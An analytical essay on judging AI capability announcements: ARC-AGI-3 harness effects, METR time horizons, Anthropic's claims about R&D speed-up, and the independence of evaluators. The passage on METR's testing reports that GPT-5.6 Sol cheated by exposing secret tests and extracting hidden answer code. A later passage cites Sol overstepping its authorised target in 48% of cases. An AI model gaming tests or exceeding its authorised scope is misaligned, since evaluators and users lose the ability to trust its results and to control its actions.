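A director rarely has to choose between moving everyone and moving nobody. She could assign a few people to the new plan, draft the job advertisements, and decide on the rest when the check arrives. Suppose that this small move costs 2 if the jump isn't real. If it is real, having started early halves the cost of the delay, and the loss if the check misses the jump falls from 40 to 30. The table compares the expected losses when delay is cheap and when it is expensive:

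| Choice | Delay costs 4 | Delay costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot now | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Never pivot | 10 | 10 |
| Wait for the check | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Make a small move, then follow the check | 3.7 | 5.3 |

When delay does little harm, the small move is slightly worse than waiting, because the strategist usually makes preparations she doesn't need. Once the harm from delay exceeds about 9, the small move becomes the best choice, but it works only if she stops when the check is negative. The few people she moved will have new projects by then, and perhaps good arguments for keeping them, so it helps to write down beforehand which result would mean returning to their old work. Untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours for much the same thing.

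The field also needs a mixture of short and long projects, even if each organisation's own decision is sound. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* describes what happens when every funder holds the same correct belief and backs only the projects it ranks highest. Suppose they all think there is a 60% chance of AGI within ten years. Each funds work that would produce results in that time, and a project that needs thirty years gets nothing, despite the 40% chance that AGI takes longer than ten. The first few million dollars spent on slow work would probably achieve more than the last few million spent on urgent work that others already fund. A funder should therefore check what others have left unfunded before changing course with them, particularly if they have all read the same announcement.

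## What makes a capability claim fit to act on?

A director who waits for an independent check still has to judge whether the check is any good. In June 2026, METR's estimates for one AI model differed by a factor of more than twenty, depending on how METR scored the model's answers. Headlines seldom include such details, but outsiders can often find them if they know what to look for.

### The same test under the same conditions

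ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the *harness*, the software that presents each game to the model and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness treats every company's models alike and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations. Astra scored 96.7% with these features and its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its score at maximum effort in the standard harness.

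OpenAI had argued for these features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI wants high scores, but its argument is reasonable because its customers use the model with these settings on. The 99.9% score matters more to someone deciding whether to buy Astra, while someone comparing it with other companies' models needs the 62.7% score.

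Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web made this comparison too, as it acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. With OpenAI's settings, the nearest comparison is 38.3% with 99.9%, though OpenAI ran the first test on public games and ARC Prize ran the second on games that are not fully public. Either way the gain is very large, and ARC Prize calls it "a noticeable step-change", so a reader who dismissed the whole result because of the faulty comparison would have missed a real improvement.

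### What counts as a success

The task lengths that METR estimated for GPT-5 and o3 are examples of its *50% time horizon*. This measures how long a skilled person would need to do a task, not how long the model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR has the model attempt tasks that take people anywhere from a second to many hours, then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR combined three sets of tasks because no single test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025.

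Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

The estimate also becomes fragile when a model can do nearly everything in the test. Suppose a model completes 70% of two-hour tasks and 30% of sixteen-hour tasks. A standard S-shaped curve through those two points gives a horizon of just under 6 hours. If the tester then accepts some answers it had rejected, raising the 30% to 60%, the horizon increases to more than 100 hours.

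METR (2026) had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated. It hid code in its trial submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, for example, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
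| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the test to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you are in boots.

A company could have advertised the 270-hour figure and a sceptic could have quoted the 11.3-hour one, each citing an independent evaluator. METR instead relied on other evidence, including test scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. Its firmer finding was that Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, which matters to anyone who plans to give Sol work they can't easily check.

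### When a company measures itself

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

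Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much AI had contributed. The ratings may be accurate, but Anthropic sells Claude and used it to judge its own usefulness. Outsiders could check the ratings fairly easily by rating a random sample of the tasks themselves.

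Anthropic also said that AI had not doubled its pace of progress. In July, it wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's tests and risks, that the model did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration and was not close to replacing its researchers. In September, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its card for Opus 5.5.

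AI can lead a large share of a company's work while speeding it up only modestly. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now take none. The remaining work takes 74% as long as the whole job did, so the company works only 1.35 times as fast. For the company to double its pace, Claude would also have to make the remaining work about 1.5 times faster. In practice, people spend time supervising Claude, and some experiments have to wait for computer chips no matter how quickly the code is written.

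The same reasoning applies to staff who say that AI makes them far more productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

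People who accept all these figures can still disagree about what they mean. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, reports that some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Measuring the pace of progress directly is a better way to decide between these views than counting the tasks that AI leads.

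METR spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index showed a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

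Anthropic was less candid in public than in private. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Anyone who assumed that AI companies always exaggerate, and so took "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean well below 2, would have underestimated the speedup while trying not to overestimate it.

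### Attempts, failures and margins of error

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, it reported a score of 52.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5 and 29.0% for Opus 5. R&D World reports that the company gave each model's score a standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, of 3.5 to 4.5 points. Fable 5.1's lead over Fable 5 is more than six times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. Opus 5's lead over Fable 5 is only about one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

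A percentage is much harder to interpret without the number of attempts. At Astra's launch, OpenAI described a new test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when its task was difficult or impossible. Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra in 0%. If Astra had 20 chances to overstep, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, but if it had 1,000, the rate is probably below 0.3%. The comparison with Sol also depends on whether Astra had its safeguards switched on.

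A list of successes without the failures has the same flaw, so Epoch's count of 2 solved out of 68 Erdős problems is much more useful than an announcement of two solutions would have been.

### Predictions made in advance

People can explain almost any result once they know it, so predictions made beforehand are better evidence. ARC Prize reports that before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even on games the AI could solve. That prediction failed when Astra, in the harness with OpenAI's memory features, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had also said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. When Astra achieved such a score, ARC Prize could say that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" without seeming to have changed its standard after seeing the result.

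An evaluator's finding is more convincing when it contradicts what the evaluator expected. Forecasts of the speed-up at Anthropic, for example, were too low. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

A company can also fix a threshold in advance and say what crossing it would mean. Anthropic had one for dramatic acceleration, so outsiders could dispute its verdict in specific terms. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and said they appeared to have crossed it.

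Brinsa writes that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The estimate is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and a company that judges whether it has passed its own threshold has a reason to prefer the lower figure. It would help to decide in advance what to do if a result is too close to call, for example to take precautions once there is a 30% chance that the threshold has been passed.

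### Evaluators who can publish bad news

Outside evaluators can be more convincing than the company, but only if they can see the relevant evidence and publish an unfavourable conclusion. METR (2026) published one in May, writing that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D. It criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Anthropic still gave METR extensive access from August.

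METR has worked under different terms with different companies. It describes a pilot assessment of four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR, these companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. For its later study of Anthropic, it sets out the terms in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The table compares them with its terms for testing Sol:

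| Assessment | What METR could see | What the company could stop it publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Internal models and non-public evidence about control of AI agents | Non-public evidence, though little that mattered to the conclusions was missing without a note |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning and some information about incidents | Any conclusion that depended on non-public information |
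| Anthropic's pace of research, August to October | Scores of unreleased models, computing data and about 15 staff interviews | Any non-public information |

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone after their review, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's only protection was its right to tell readers about the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

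The embedded evaluators Anthropic promised in September should have broader access. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they are to come from several organisations and see systems and data comparable to what employees see. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic wants them to verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor important measurements.

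ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that the company's work with METR had begun well before that promise and was separate from it. METR's November findings are therefore not the promise's first results. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) discusses another precedent, in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic earlier in 2026 looking for weaknesses. These cases show that a company can let outsiders in without disaster, but they don't show what the embedded evaluators will be free to publish.

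State laws have so far done more for disclosure than for independent checking. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes several that require companies to publish an account of their safety practices, and argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. A company can comply fully with such a law and still choose all the evidence the public sees. The White House accord of 29 September mentions an external auditor, but no court can enforce the accord.

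Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, point out that even when regulation is binding, the work it requires happens inside the company. They also note that when the United Kingdom made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors. Common reporting rules for AI might similarly change what companies do, and would give auditors figures to check.

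### Four objections

Evaluators who depend on a company's permission can examine only what it allows. Anthropic reported that in one week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D went to safety work. According to Globaia, METR had planned to look at how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached a conclusion. The 6% may be accurate, but the public has to take Anthropic's word for it. A legal right of access would do more to solve this problem than another voluntary promise.

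Evaluators may also become too friendly with the companies they study. An organisation that publishes a harsh report risks losing its access, and its staff may hope to work for the company. Evaluators could also be biased in the other direction, since people who worry about AI are more likely to become evaluators. METR's criticism in May and its surprise in November are evidence against both suspicions, though two episodes can't rule them out. Several evaluators that don't depend on the same company for money or access would be a better safeguard than trusting one organisation to be impartial.

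Secrecy is sometimes justified. McCandlish accepted that the deletions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would give other developers "a roadmap" and make the risks worse. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive, so safety and self-interest both favoured deleting it. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer deletions and suggests that Congress should obtain the full report. A small group of officials could then check METR's reasoning without publishing the methods. Until someone checks it, readers can give METR's conclusion considerable weight because of METR's record, but less than if they could see the evidence.

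The last objection is that tests lag behind the models. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that tracks AI, reports that models master in months evaluations meant to stay difficult for years. METR's time horizons are less reliable above 16 hours, and outsiders may not be able to test the newest systems. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher mainly because it included unreleased models. An outdated test can therefore make a sceptic overconfident. This lag is a good reason to test models before their release and to treat a perfect score as a minimum estimate of a model's ability, but it doesn't justify believing whatever a company says about a model nobody else has seen.

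### What to ask before acting on an announcement

- Did the old and new models take the same test, with the same software and settings? If not, look for a comparison in which they did.
- Who decided what counted as a success, and would another reasonable rule change the result much?
- Does the figure measure the thing you need to know? The share of tasks that AI leads is not a speed-up, and a 50% horizon is a poor guide to work that has to succeed nearly every time.
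- How many attempts were there, how many failed, and how large is the margin of error?
- Could the company have stopped an unfavourable result from appearing, and did it remove any of the evidence?
- Is a better check coming soon, and can you undo what you are about to do?

### How to warn without losing the next audience

- Give a probability. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions from "very low" in July to "low" in September, and nobody can tell from those words whether the estimate had doubled or risen tenfold. In the experiments on forecasts, people also coped better with false alarms when they had seen a probability.
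- Give a date by which the event should have happened, and say how likely you think it is to happen later.
- Separate what a model can do from what people will do with it. "This model can take over a small company's network" is a claim that testers can check now, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview. "Criminals will use it to attack hospitals" also depends on the criminals and on the hospitals' defences.
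- Name an observation that would prove you wrong, and let somebody else look for it. For a claim about a model's abilities, this could be failure in all of 20 attempts at a task that an outside tester has chosen.
- Say beforehand what you would conclude if nothing happened. If you expect safeguards to prevent the harm, explain what evidence would show that they had worked.
- Publish the outcome when the date arrives, including the warnings that came to nothing.
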